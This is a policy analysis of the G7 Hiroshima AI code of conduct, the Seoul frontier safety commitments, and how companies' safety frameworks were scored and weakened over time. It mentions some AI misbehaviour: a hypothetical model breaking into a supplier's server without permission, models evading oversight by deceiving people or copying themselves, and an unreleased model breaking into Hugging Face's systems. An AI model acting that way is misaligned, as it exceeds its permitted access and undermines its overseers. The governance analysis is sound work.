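Now suppose that two weeks after release the model, working for a customer, logs in to a supplier's server without permission. The developer should fix the fault and share information about it, including with public authorities "as appropriate". No passage specifically calls for telling the supplier. The customer is a deployer, so it falls under the principles for all AI actors and should also have been watching for problems. Neither text sets out how to divide responsibility between the developer and the customer, and Habuka and Socol de la Osa list this among the matters the G7 should examine next.

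### Criticisms of the text

The example depends at almost every stage on words that the G7 left undefined. The code uses "risk-based" five times without explaining it. The term seems to mean only that developers should take more care where the danger is greater, and developers estimate that danger themselves. In the EU's AI Act, legislators classify the risks. Under the code, two companies with similar models could reach opposite conclusions and both call their approach risk-based.

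The missing thresholds are a more serious fault, because without them the code cannot specify when a company should stop. A threshold would link a test result to a consequence. For example, a model that gives a novice substantial help with a biological weapon would stay unreleased until its safeguards had passed an outside test. Instead of thresholds, the code has only the adjectives "unreasonable" and "substantial". The companies' reporting questionnaire has not filled the gap. *Unmitigated?* (2026) notes that the latest version invites companies to describe contexts in which their systems could pose intolerable risk, but does not ask which risks they actually face.

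The code names no overseer either. It encourages companies to set up "self-assessment mechanisms", and in it the G7 governments promise only to develop proposals for monitoring. In a later plan, the G7 limited monitoring to organisations that commit to the code voluntarily. The result was the reporting framework, which the OECD's *The G7 Hiroshima AI Process* describes as based on the eleven actions. Nobody is responsible for deciding whether a company has broken the code, and people harmed by a system have nowhere to complain. 春夏冬 reports that the ministers considered a high-level group on frontier models at their October 2026 meeting, but only as an option and as a way for governments to coordinate.

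Habuka and Socol de la Osa support the code and want the G7 to build on it, but conclude that its lack of specificity limits its practical use. They recommend a shared glossary, categories of risk, standard formats for transparency and incident reports, certification of high-risk systems, repeated audits and a means of redress. On redress, they suggest that G7 members discuss shifting the burden of proof, so that a victim would not have to show how a system caused the damage. They also want a list of typical risks, such as invented facts, deepfakes and job losses. Such a list seems less urgent, since the code already names seven kinds of risk and its main weakness is its guidance on what to do after finding one.

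The loose definition of an advanced AI system also drew comment, for instance in the law firm Cleary Gottlieb's memo *G7 Leaders Publish AI Code of Conduct*. The October 2023 draft of the G7's *International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* covered "advanced AI systems, such as foundation models and generative AI". The final versions of both the principles and the code refer to "the most advanced" systems, which narrows the scope but doesn't make the boundary clearer. Habuka and Socol de la Osa mention computing power, the size and quality of the dataset, and the types of input and output as possible criteria.

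Other critics object to what the text leaves out. *The Gender Code* (Cupać, 2025) compares how international AI documents treat gender. It finds that neither the Hiroshima code nor the principles mention gender, though their provisions on bias and discrimination could cover it. The code also does not explicitly call for diverse development teams. By contrast, UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics has a separate set of policy measures on gender.

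*Securing the Future of GenAI* (2024) assesses the code more favourably, finding it unusually specific about who is responsible and what they should do. This is true compared with the general principles that governments issued before 2023. A company that takes the code seriously can get a reasonable checklist from it, but outsiders will have trouble using the same list to establish whether the company has done enough.

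At least one developer had similar reservations. MLex reported from Paris in February 2025 that Sara Hooker, then vice president of research at Cohere, questioned how actionable voluntary commitments would be in the long term. She did see value in the common set of questions the OECD had drawn up for the Hiroshima code.

### The argument for a flexible text

The G7 anticipated some of this criticism in the preamble, which allows jurisdictions to "take their own unique approaches to implementing these actions". Prescribing one regulator, one kind of audit or one set of legal duties would have conflicted with some members' legal systems. The drafters also expected regulation to follow before long. Coinspeaker's *G7 Nations Forge Ahead with AI Code of Conduct* reports that in October 2023 Věra Jourová of the European Commission called a code of conduct a strong foundation for safety and a bridge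 until regulation was in place.

Habuka and Socol de la Osa give the fullest version of the argument. They compared the code with the existing and planned rules of Canada, the EU, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States and found them highly compatible. A country can refer to the code in its law, copy parts of it, or use it to bring particular rules closer to those of other countries. Japan has already built the guiding principles into its voluntary AI Guidelines for Business. If others did the same, a company that sells in several countries could avoid repeating much of its compliance work.

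However, the compatibility is weaker evidence than it looks, because almost any law is compatible with a request for "appropriate measures". It would be stronger evidence if following the code left a company with noticeably less to do under national law.

The argument also explains some of the gaps better than others. Legal systems differ in who enforces a rule and how, which is a good reason to let each country choose its own overseer. But whether a model can help someone make a pathogen depends much less on the legal system. The G7 could have agreed on which test results should delay a release and still let each member decide whether to enforce that by statute, contract or persuasion. The code probably lacks thresholds because in 2023 nobody knew how to measure most of these dangers reliably.

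That reason should weaken as testing improves, and the G7 promised in the code to review and update it "as necessary". But revision does not seem to be a priority. The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group (2026), made up of countries that support the process, adopted an action plan in March 2026 consisting largely of workshops, training and comparisons with other frameworks. Its only item on AI agents, the kind of system in the example above, is a session that Singapore offered to lead. The group cannot amend a G7 text itself, but the plan also contains no proposal that the G7 revise the code.

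Japan still defends the flexible approach. ASCII.jp's *高市首相、フロンティアAIの「制御の喪失」リスクに言及 悪用だけでなく、人が止められなくなる危険性も* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told a French-hosted meeting on 9 November 2026 that there are various ways to make frontier AI safe, including different forms of oversight. The G7 has begun to address measurement. According to Jiji Press' *G7 Ministers Vow Closer Cooperation on AI Safety*, the ministers agreed at their October 2026 meeting to consider common methods for assessing AI risks.

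## 2024: countries outside the G7 join the Hiroshima process

In 2024 the G7 sought other governments' support for the finished code. Italy held the G7 presidency that year, but Japan was chairing the OECD's ministerial council and used the council's meeting in Paris to seek this support. Prime Minister Fumio Kishida launched the Friends Group at a side event there on 2 May, with 49 members, including the G7 countries and the EU.

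Kishida pledged that day to take the lead in forming global rules on generative AI through the new group, as Nordot (2024) reported. He gave its members the narrower task of working with Japan to implement the guiding principles and code that the G7 had already issued, according to Digital Watch's *The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group kicks off*.

### The members

*Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners' Community* (2025), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, lists 57 countries and the EU as members of the Friends Group in October 2025. Nine of the countries joined after the launch, so the founders were 48 countries and the EU. Thirty-six of the 48 belonged to the OECD. The other twelve were Argentina, India, Laos, Serbia, Singapore, Thailand, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and five EU states outside the OECD. No African government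 was among the founders.

Kenya joined on 14 May 2024, and Brunei and Nigeria on 30 May, according to the ministry's *News & Updates* page. Israel, Cambodia and Viet Nam followed later that year, and Malaysia, Indonesia and Egypt in 2025. By March 2026 the group had 66 members, according to the ministry's *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process* (2026). Switzerland is among the newest members, as are the Philippines, Senegal and Peru, which a ministry briefing named in February 2026.

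| Region | Member countries, October 2025 | Joined by March 2026 (incomplete) |
|---|---|---|
| **Europe** | 31: all 27 EU states, Iceland, Norway, Serbia, United Kingdom | Switzerland |
| **Southeast Asia** | 8: Brunei, Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Viet Nam | Philippines |
| **Latin America** | 5: Argentina, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, Mexico | Peru |
| **Africa** | 3: Egypt, Kenya, Nigeria | Senegal |
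| **Middle East** | 3: Israel, Türkiye, UAE | |
| **East Asia** | 2: Japan, South Korea | |
| **North America** | 2: Canada, United States | |
| **Oceania** | 2: Australia, New Zealand | |
| **South Asia** | 1: India | |

More than half of the countries on the October 2025 list are European. The list includes few of Africa's 54 states and no countries from the Caribbean, Central Asia or the Pacific islands. China is not on it either, although it has frontier developers. Brazil, the largest country in Latin America, attended the March 2026 meeting only as an observer.

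### What members agree to and what they receive

*Economic Diplomacy*, from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes the group's members as countries and regions that "endorse the spirit of the process". Joining is voluntary and does not oblige a government to make its companies follow the code. Members can also regulate more strictly, as Kenya is preparing to do.

Members meet online regularly and in person about once a year, according to the communications ministry's *ICT国際戦略の推進* (2026). Japan hosted the first in-person meeting in Tokyo on 27 and 28 February 2025. About 40 of the 55 member countries and regions at the time took part. The ministry's aims for the meeting were to work with more countries beyond the G7, train officials from developing countries, and get more AI developers to report on how they apply the code, according to its *広島ＡＩプロセス等の国際動向* (2025).

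Attendance fell to 34 members at the second meeting, in March 2026, even though membership had grown. Nine countries sent ministers. Participants split into four rooms for about three hours of discussion, and an official from Singapore moderated one of the rooms. The World Bank, a co-host, announced an "AI Academy" to train people in the Global South. Japan's development agency, JICA, plans to expand an online AI course it ran in 2025.

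Training of this kind can help a ministry with only a few AI specialists. But governments other than Japan's lead little of the work. In the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group's action plan for 2026, the only other governments leading projects are those of Singapore, Thailand and Egypt. Companies, charities and international organisations lead the rest.

One of Singapore's projects compares the Hiroshima code with the expanded AI guide of ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states. The group's chair, Yoichi Iida, wrote in slides from November 2025 that the two texts differ in structure but have much the same content. Iida, who advises Japan's communications ministry and also chairs the OECD's digital policy committee, proposed sharing experience of the code with ASEAN so that the two texts would fit together in practice. This could spare companies in the region some duplicated work,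 but in the exchange Iida describes, ASEAN would mostly learn from the G7 code.

### The Partners Community

Japan added a Partners Community for companies, charities and international organisations at the February 2025 meeting. It began with 16 partners and had 38 by March 2026. They attend meetings, brief governments and encourage developers to report. Partners pay no fee and take on no obligations, so a company can join without following the code. Still, most of the developers and deployers among them had submitted reports, according to a January 2026 study of the reporting framework by Brookings and the Center for Democracy and Technology.

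Of the 26 partners in October 2025, 18 were companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. All were American or Japanese, or the Japanese arms of American firms, except Impact AI, from South Africa, whose government had not joined the Friends Group. The accounting firm EY, the Indian company Infosys and the Canadian research institute Mila have since become partners.

The partners' promises in the action plan vary in substance. SaferAI, a European charity, offered a workshop on modelling large-scale risks from frontier AI. Autodesk's entry instead lists things the company has already done, such as publishing more than 40 "transparency cards" about AI features in its products. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft are among those leading seminars on AI governance for members, so officials from countries with little expertise may learn about the subject partly from companies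 they might later want to oversee.

Partners do not have to agree with the voluntary approach. In June 2025, the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an American charity in the group, urged the G7 to turn the principles into enforceable law, as CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process* records.

### Who may report to the OECD

Belonging to the Friends Group does not give a country's companies the right to take part in the reporting framework. The OECD accepts an organisation only if it is based in a jurisdiction that meets at least one of three conditions:

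- it is a member of the OECD
- it is a member of the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), a group of governments that the OECD secretariat supports
- it adheres to the OECD's Recommendation on AI, which countries outside the OECD can also join

The third condition probably exists because the code builds on the principles in that Recommendation. But the rule leaves out many of the governments Japan recruited. Brookings counted 13 Friends Group countries whose organisations cannot report: Brunei, Bulgaria, Cambodia, Croatia, Cyprus, Indonesia, Kenya, Laos, Malaysia, Nigeria, Thailand, the UAE and Viet Nam.

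The EU adheres to the Recommendation, but Brookings could not establish whether this qualifies organisations in Bulgaria, Croatia and Cyprus. Indonesia and Thailand are in the process of joining the OECD, and membership would qualify organisations there.

Of the eight Southeast Asian countries that had joined by October 2025, only Singapore met the conditions. The OECD would not list a company in Jakarta that trained a large model, endorsed the code and followed all eleven actions, even though Indonesia supports the process. A company in Brazil could report because Brazil adheres to the Recommendation, although the Brazilian government has only observed the Friends Group.

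The OECD enforces this condition. Its *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, which opened in March 2026, kept a test of jurisdiction, according to the pilot's FAQ. The secretariat checks that an organisation passes this test, has answered every question and has provided working links, but does not check whether the answers are true. It can also remove an organisation from the list if it later finds that the jurisdiction was not eligible.

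How much the excluded organisations lose is debatable. A listing is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance, and a company can publish an account of its safety practices anywhere. The governments concerned probably care more about reports from the foreign developers whose models their citizens use, and most of those developers are eligible. The exclusion matters more for local companies that want to show foreign customers they meet an international standard. Brookings mentions significant AI development in Indonesia, the UAE, Thailand and Nigeria.

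The rule only partly explains the narrow range of reports. A guide from Japan's communications ministry lists the 25 organisations that had reported by 1 May 2026, and none is from Southeast Asia, Africa or Latin America. Organisations in Singapore, Egypt, Chile and Mexico could have taken part but did not.

Brookings recommends opening the framework to every Friends Group country and perhaps adding a lighter version for organisations with fewer resources. The first change seems hard to object to, since Japan wants the group to bring in more reporting organisations and the OECD does not judge the content of reports. An excluded government can also make its own companies eligible by adhering to the Recommendation.

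### What governments hoped to gain

Governments that joined have mostly described the benefits in general terms. The UAE's minister for AI, Omar Al Olama, presented membership as a sign of the country's standing. He wrote that the UAE had been "selected" and pointed out that it was the only Arab country in the group, according to The National's *UAE selected for Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group* (2024). Japan describes the group as voluntary, so "selected" probably makes joining sound more competitive than it was.

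Cambodia has emphasised the chance to present its own experience. Its Ministry of Post and Telecommunications reports that the minister, Chea Vandeth, gave a keynote speech at the March 2026 meeting on how the country adopts and governs AI, and that he stressed cooperation on shared challenges. Cambodia is not a member of the G7 or the OECD, and the Friends Group let its minister address officials from both.

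Thailand's stated aim is more specific. In the action plan, its foreign ministry offered to co-host a workshop where participants would test a prototype of the OECD's AI policy toolkit and contribute Southeast Asian views. The workshop gives Thailand some influence over a practical tool, though its purpose is to align policy with the existing Hiroshima process and OECD principles. It also gives Thai officials a chance to work with the OECD, which Thailand is trying to join.

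Australia, which is closer to the G7 than any of these countries, made the most direct claim about influence. In *Australia joins Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group*, its Department of Industry, Science and Resources said it hoped the group would "help ensure diverse Indo-Pacific voices can add to the topic".

### A voice, or support for a finished text

The sceptical view is largely right about the code itself. The G7 had finished the text six months before the Friends Group existed. It promised in the preamble to review the code through "ongoing inclusive multistakeholder consultations", but the preamble does not give the group a vote or even a right to comment. According to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Vice-Minister Akiko Ikuina said at the close of the February 2025 meeting that the process was moving "from the formation of global governance for AI to its implementation". Japan's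 accounts of the group's two meetings do not mention any change to the code at a member's request.

The G7 also controlled the questionnaire for companies. According to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024), a G7 working group asked the OECD to develop it. The G7 countries agreed on the final version in December 2024. Other governments have since had a chance to influence it through GPAI, whose ministers included a more accessible and more widely used reporting framework among their priorities, according to the OECD. But many Friends Group countries are not GPAI members and so don't have this chance.

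The argument for the group is that regular contact can be useful even if members draft nothing new. Takemi, a researcher at the University of Tokyo who has advised the Japanese government, argues in *Cultivating Cooperation through Sustained Dialogue* that consultations, meetings and reports have helped participants develop a shared vocabulary and comparable practices. Takemi also cites a week-long course that Japan ran for officials from Brazil and six Southeast Asian countries. This is plausible, and a shared vocabulary would help if the members ever negotiated a new text. But Takemi's evidence is mostly that the meetings and courses took place, which does not show that any government changed its policy or that any company changed its practices.

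A finished text also has a practical advantage, because governments can join without reopening old disputes. The G20, which includes China, India and Brazil, tried to negotiate a declaration at its digital ministers' meeting in South Africa in September 2025. According to Iida's slides, the United States and others objected, and the hosts had to issue a chair's statement instead. A negotiation over the Hiroshima code among 66 members might well have ended the same way.

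The G7 could consult the Friends Group's members without negotiating every sentence with them. It could send them a draft when it next reviews the code, publish their comments and explain which ones it accepted. The G7 already promises consultation in the preamble, and the Friends Group meets often enough for this.

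## 2024 and after: the Seoul pledges and whether companies kept their promises

Three weeks after Japan launched the Friends Group, Britain and South Korea hosted an AI summit in Seoul. On 21 May 2024 they announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Unlike the Hiroshima code, these include a promise to state how much risk is too much and to stop if that level is reached.

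### What the companies promised in Seoul

Nine of the sixteen were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Zhipu AI was the only Chinese company. The other six came from middle powers: Cohere (Canada), Mistral AI (France), Naver and Samsung Electronics (South Korea), and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute (United Arab Emirates). The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organisations had joined by 7 February 2025. METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, lists 20 in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The four newcomers are Magic and Nvidia (United States) and 01.AI and MiniMax (China).

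Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. According to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the framework should set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless the company reduced them. It should explain how the company chose the thresholds and what it will do if a model reaches one. If no safeguard can keep the risks below the thresholds, the companies commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

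*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reproduces an example from Meta of a catastrophic outcome, in which a model breaks into a fully patched corporate network from start to finish without human help. Under the Seoul promise, Meta would have to stop if it built such a model and could not make it safe enough.

The companies choose the thresholds themselves. They should take advice from "trusted actors", including, "as appropriate", their home governments, meaning those of the countries where they are headquartered. The United States might therefore have some say over Google's thresholds and South Korea over Naver's, but countries whose citizens only use the models have none.

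The text also gives companies a way out of their commitments, because it describes everything in its eight numbered paragraphs, including the promise to stop, as approaches that "may evolve", as long as companies publish their reasons for any change.

The Seoul pledges immediately raised some doubts. Computer Weekly recalled that at the previous summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, four developers had agreed to let governments test models before release. Politico had reported in April 2024 that three of them had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute pre-release access. When asked whether voluntary commitments were enough, the British technology ministry replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

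### What the governments signed

In Seoul, governments signed separate documents that place no duties on companies. Leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed the Seoul Declaration on 21 May. In it, they support putting the Hiroshima code into practice but only "note" the companies' commitments (Australian government, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024).

The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed the Seoul Ministerial Statement. They planned to work with companies, academics and civil society to identify thresholds at which a frontier model's risks would be severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready before the French summit. The statement names two dangerous capabilities a model might have: helping people outside governments make or use chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight, for example by deceiving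 people or copying itself without permission.

The statement offered middle powers and smaller states a more promising route to influence than the company pledge. Chile, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda all signed it. If the signatories had agreed on common thresholds, those countries would have helped to set the limits that companies otherwise set alone. But the statement expresses an "ambition" to develop proposals and does not commit anyone to adopt them, and the companies' frameworks still use their own thresholds.

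China took part in the discussions in person, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, but did not sign the ministers' statement, although the Chinese company Zhipu signed the company pledge.

### Which companies published a framework

Many companies missed the deadline or met it only in part. The Midas Project, an American watchdog, reported in a press release that most of the original signatories, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had not fulfilled every part of the promise (*New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*, Journal of Cyber Policy, 2025). In March 2025 METR still had only a draft from xAI and nothing from Nvidia. Both companies published later that year.

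By December 2025, twelve of the 20 companies had published a framework. Six had not: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework was for AI that runs on devices such as phones. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) still counts twelve published frameworks in September 2026.

The companies agreed to publish a framework by a fixed date, whether or not they had a frontier model by then. A company that published none might reply that the Seoul text applies only to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, which probably excludes most of what IBM or Mistral makes. This is a fair reason for not testing a small model for weapons risks, but a weaker one for not publishing a framework. Cohere and Naver are not at the frontier either, and both published one.

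Among companies from middle powers, Cohere, Naver and G42 published frameworks, Samsung published one that covers only devices, and Mistral and the Technology Innovation Institute published none. The deadline was a summit hosted by France, whose leading developer is Mistral.

### How companies scored on the White House commitments

Checking whether a company does what it promised is much harder than checking whether it has published a document. The fullest attempt concerns the promises to the White House. Wang and colleagues used the wording of those commitments to write 30 indicators, between two and seven for each commitment. Their study covers the fifteen companies that signed in 2023 and Apple, which joined in July 2024.

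Two researchers scored every company on all 30 indicators, a total of 480 decisions. They agreed on about three-quarters of these, and the whole team settled the rest. Only the companies' own documents counted, not leaks, press reports or outsiders' analyses.

OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77) and Microsoft (73). Apple came last with 13 percent. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, and the eight that joined in September averaged 45. The September group had more than fifteen months before the cut-off, so Wang and colleagues suspect the July group's existing practices fitted the commitments better.

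The companies seem to have best kept their promise to mark AI-made sound and images, scoring 92 percent on average. Many earned the points only because they make no models that produce such content. The eight that do make them averaged 84 percent, still higher than for any other commitment. All sixteen companies also reported what their models can do, which helps them sell the models.

Companies scored worst on protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17 percent in one place and 23 percent in another, only because they score Palantir at zero in the first and 100 percent in the second. Either way, at least ten companies published no evidence of keeping this promise. Companies also scored poorly, at 34 percent, on rewards and other channels for outsiders who report flaws. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had evidence of sharing non-public information with the government, through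 agreements with the US AI Safety Institute.

Some of these scores may be low because companies did not disclose what they had done. They promised to publish information about their conduct only in the commitment on public reporting, and a company may have good reasons not to describe how it guards its model weights. Nondisclosure is a less convincing explanation for a missing reward scheme, which cannot work unless outsiders know about it.

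Some companies have given their own accounts of how they kept their promises. Meta claimed it had met the information-sharing commitment by publishing material about its models' capabilities and limitations. Wang and colleagues counted this as public reporting and looked for something more, such as exchanges with other companies. Salesforce pointed to its rewards for people who find security flaws, but had not said that these covered its AI systems. Anthropic has a web page that lists each of its promises alongside what it has done to meet them. Other companies could easily do the same, although the page is still Anthropic's own judgement of its conduct.

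### How SaferAI scored the safety frameworks

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, the charity that offered the Friends Group a workshop on risk modelling, evaluated how the twelve frameworks compare with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They first published the evaluation in December 2025, and the scores here come from a revised version.

They used 65 criteria in four groups, each worth a quarter of the total:

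- identifying risks, including ones nobody has listed yet
- analysing risks and setting the level the company will accept
- treating risks through security, safeguards and monitoring
- governance, such as who decides, who audits and what the board sees

Within each group, they gave more weight to the criteria they considered more important. A framework could score anywhere from 0 percent on a criterion, if it did not mention the subject, to 100 percent, if its treatment was exemplary. Phrases such as "we may consider" scored lower than firm commitments.

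| Company | White House commitments | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | 80% | 34% |
| **OpenAI** | 83% | 33% |
| **G42** | Did not sign | 24% |
| **Meta** | 67% | 21% |
| **Google** | 77% | 20% |
| **Amazon** | 67% | 18% |
| **Microsoft** | 73% | 18% |
| **Nvidia** | 50% | 16% |
| **xAI** | Did not sign | 16% |
| **Magic** | Did not sign | 11% |
| **Naver** | Did not sign | 10% |
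| **Cohere** | 43% | 8% |

The two columns measure different things, so the drop from one to the other does not mean that companies behaved worse after Seoul. The White House study gave a point for any adequate evidence of a step, while SaferAI compared the frameworks with an ideal that no AI company has met. It is more useful to compare them with what is already feasible. A company that copied the best passage on each criterion from the other frameworks would score 54 percent, three times the median of 18 percent.

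Companies scored low on the points that matter most for the Seoul promise. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept, usually because it used words such as "severe" without a way to measure them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that the policies set conditions for halting development or deployment, but Stelling and colleagues find many of these conditions weak. Meta would stop only if a model would "uniquely enable" one of its catastrophic scenarios, so a model no more dangerous than a rival's might pass. In its framework, xAI writes only that it "may" shut a system down temporarily.

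These scores depend heavily on how much a company writes. Amazon's framework scored highest on protection against theft and escape, with nearly three pages of detail, including its encryption standards. xAI scored zero there because it stated only that it had appropriate security. Amazon's security may well be better, but the scores don't prove it. G42's third place also calls for some caution, since SaferAI helped write the company's framework. Stelling and colleagues disclose this, and add that companies with less capable models may find it easier to publish ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out.

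A company's conduct can also differ from its framework. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report such results. Its draft framework had set specific capability thresholds. Grok 4 exceeded those for cyber capabilities, and the final version, published in August, no longer included them. Outsiders could notice this only because the draft was specific enough to compare with test results.

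### How the frameworks have changed

In most cases, nobody outside the companies has traced such changes. Zhu did so by comparing successive versions of seven companies' frameworks, commitment by commitment, and recording which became stronger or weaker. Zhu then checked whether readers could learn of each change and its direction from the company's own announcement or list of changes.

| Revision | Weakened, removed or moved to another document | Strengthened | Added | Changes the company did not clearly identify |
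|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI, April 2025** | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% |
| **Google DeepMind, version 3.0, 2025** | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% |
| **Anthropic, February 2026** | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% |
| **Google DeepMind, version 3.1, 2026** | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% |
| **Meta, 2026** | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% |
| **Microsoft, 2026** | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% |
| **Naver, 2026** | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% |
| **xAI, June 2026** | 24 | 10 | 10 | No account published |

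Across all twelve revisions Zhu traced, 306 existing commitments changed in substance, and 75 percent of them became weaker, disappeared or moved elsewhere. Many other commitments stayed the same and companies added 173 new ones, so the frameworks did not lose three-quarters of their content. The count also gives a minor reporting duty the same weight as a promise to halt development. Versions of Claude, Anthropic's model, did much of the coding, and no second person checked it independently. The broad pattern held when different versions of Claude repeated the coding, but a human check would be useful, especially because Anthropic is one of the companies assessed.

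The evidence is clearer on the Seoul promise to explain changes in public. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions. Other companies published accounts, but a reader could not clearly identify 64 percent of their changes from those accounts. For about half of these unclear changes, the company at least mentioned the general subject.

Google DeepMind made one of its thresholds vaguer in 2025. The threshold had covered models that speed up AI research substantially, for example to twice the rate of 2020–2024. The new version refers only to "historical rates", which is much harder to test, although the company's announcement described its capability levels as "sharpened".

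OpenAI's revision of April 2025 drew more attention. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would now consider releasing a model with "critical" risk if a rival had already released a similar one. Previously it had ruled out releasing anything above "medium" risk. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the update as a sharper focus on the risks that matter most, with stronger requirements for reducing them. Its list of changes includes the new clause about rivals but, according to Zhu, does not mention that an earlier commitment to keep enabling outside research and government access was reduced to an option to use outside testers. That omission is especially important to governments that want to test models themselves.

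Anthropic made the most important change in February 2026, when it dropped the implied promise to pause if it could not keep risks acceptable. It also moved its strictest security standard, meant to stop theft by hostile states, into its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic (2026) argued that it could not meet the highest requirements alone and that governments had been slow to act. Its thresholds had also been harder to apply than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high.

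That is a serious problem for the Seoul approach, which assumes that someone can tell when a model has crossed a threshold. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* identifies another problem: when one laboratory weakens its standards, competition gives the others a reason to follow.

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, share the concern about imitation and think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They still came to view the change fairly favourably. The old policy already let Anthropic relax its safeguards if competitors did not match them, and they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. A threshold that triggers a costly pause also gives a company a reason not to admit reaching it. In exchange, Anthropic now promises to report every three to six months on the overall risk from its models, including some it uses only internally.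 It kept its existing safeguards.

This is a reasonable defence of honesty, but it leaves Anthropic's framework without the central Seoul promise. The Seoul text lets companies change their approach if they explain why. Anthropic explained its change at length, so it can cite that provision in its defence, but xAI cannot.

Some of these documents now have legal consequences. A California law in force since January 2026 requires large developers to publish a justification within 30 days of any material change to their framework. Developers can also be fined up to $1 million for each violation of that framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains unclear. The law may make companies keep their commitments, but it also gives them a reason to commit to less.

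In August 2026 OpenAI faced the situation the Seoul commitments anticipate. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence that the company's unreleased model Astra might meet the "Critical" threshold for cyber capabilities. Another unreleased OpenAI model had also broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

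The pause is evidence that a threshold can affect what a company does, although the break-in alone might have prompted it. But Stelling and colleagues had found that OpenAI's framework detailed security measures only for the lower "High" level, not for "Critical". Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework, so OpenAI was revising its rules for the most dangerous models when it may already have built one. It has since released versions of Astra to the public.

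## 2025: the first round of public reports

Companies published their Seoul frameworks on their own websites, each in its own format. For the Hiroshima code, the G7 wanted organisations to answer a common set of questions, with all the answers collected in one place. The OECD opened a reporting framework for this purpose in February 2025, and 25 organisations had completed it by the end of the year.

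### How the questionnaire came about

The plan dates from the Trento Declaration, which G7 ministers adopted on 15 March 2024 under Italy's presidency. According to the UK government, the G7 asked the OECD, in line with the declaration, to find ways to monitor how organisations apply the code. G7 leaders backed the idea at their summit in Apulia that June.

Outside experts helped with the draft. *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025) lists 17 contributing organisations. Fourteen were companies or parts of companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The other three were the German research centre DFKI, the French testing laboratory LNE and the charity SaferAI. Many of the companies that the G7 hoped would answer the questions therefore helped write them. They knew best what they could answer,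 but they also had a reason to prefer easy questions.

Twenty organisations from ten countries tested the draft between 9 July and 6 September 2024. They included developers, start-ups, research institutions and firms specialising in compliance and auditing. After presenting the results to the G7 on 18 September, the OECD planned to compare the draft with other reporting schemes, cut duplication and build an online form. It launched the finished version on 7 February 2025, to coincide with the AI Action Summit in Paris.

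### Seven themes and 39 questions

The OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* groups its questions under seven themes and links each theme to actions in the code.

| Theme | Questions | Actions of the code | Example of what the OECD asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Identifying and evaluating risks** | 8 | 1, 4, 6, 10 | How the organisation defines risks, "such as unreasonable risks" |
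| **Managing risks and information security** | 8 | 1, 2, 4, 6, 10, 11 | How it protects unreleased model weights |
| **Transparency about advanced AI systems** | 5 | 3, 4, 5, 10, 11 | Whether it gives information about the sources of training data |
| **Governance and incidents** | 8 | 2, 4, 5, 10, 11 | Whether it reports incidents publicly |
| **Marking AI-generated content** | 2 | 7, 10 | Whether it uses labels or watermarks |
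| **Research on safety and social risks** | 4 | 1, 7, 8 | What it does to reduce environmental risks from AI |
| **Human and global interests** | 4 | 9 | Whether it supports digital literacy |

Many of the 39 questions contain several others, so answering them takes more work than the total suggests. The one on information security has five parts, which range from model weights to insider threats. Organisations give a plain yes or no to only one question, on whether they use incident reports to identify risks. They answer the rest in their own words and at any length.

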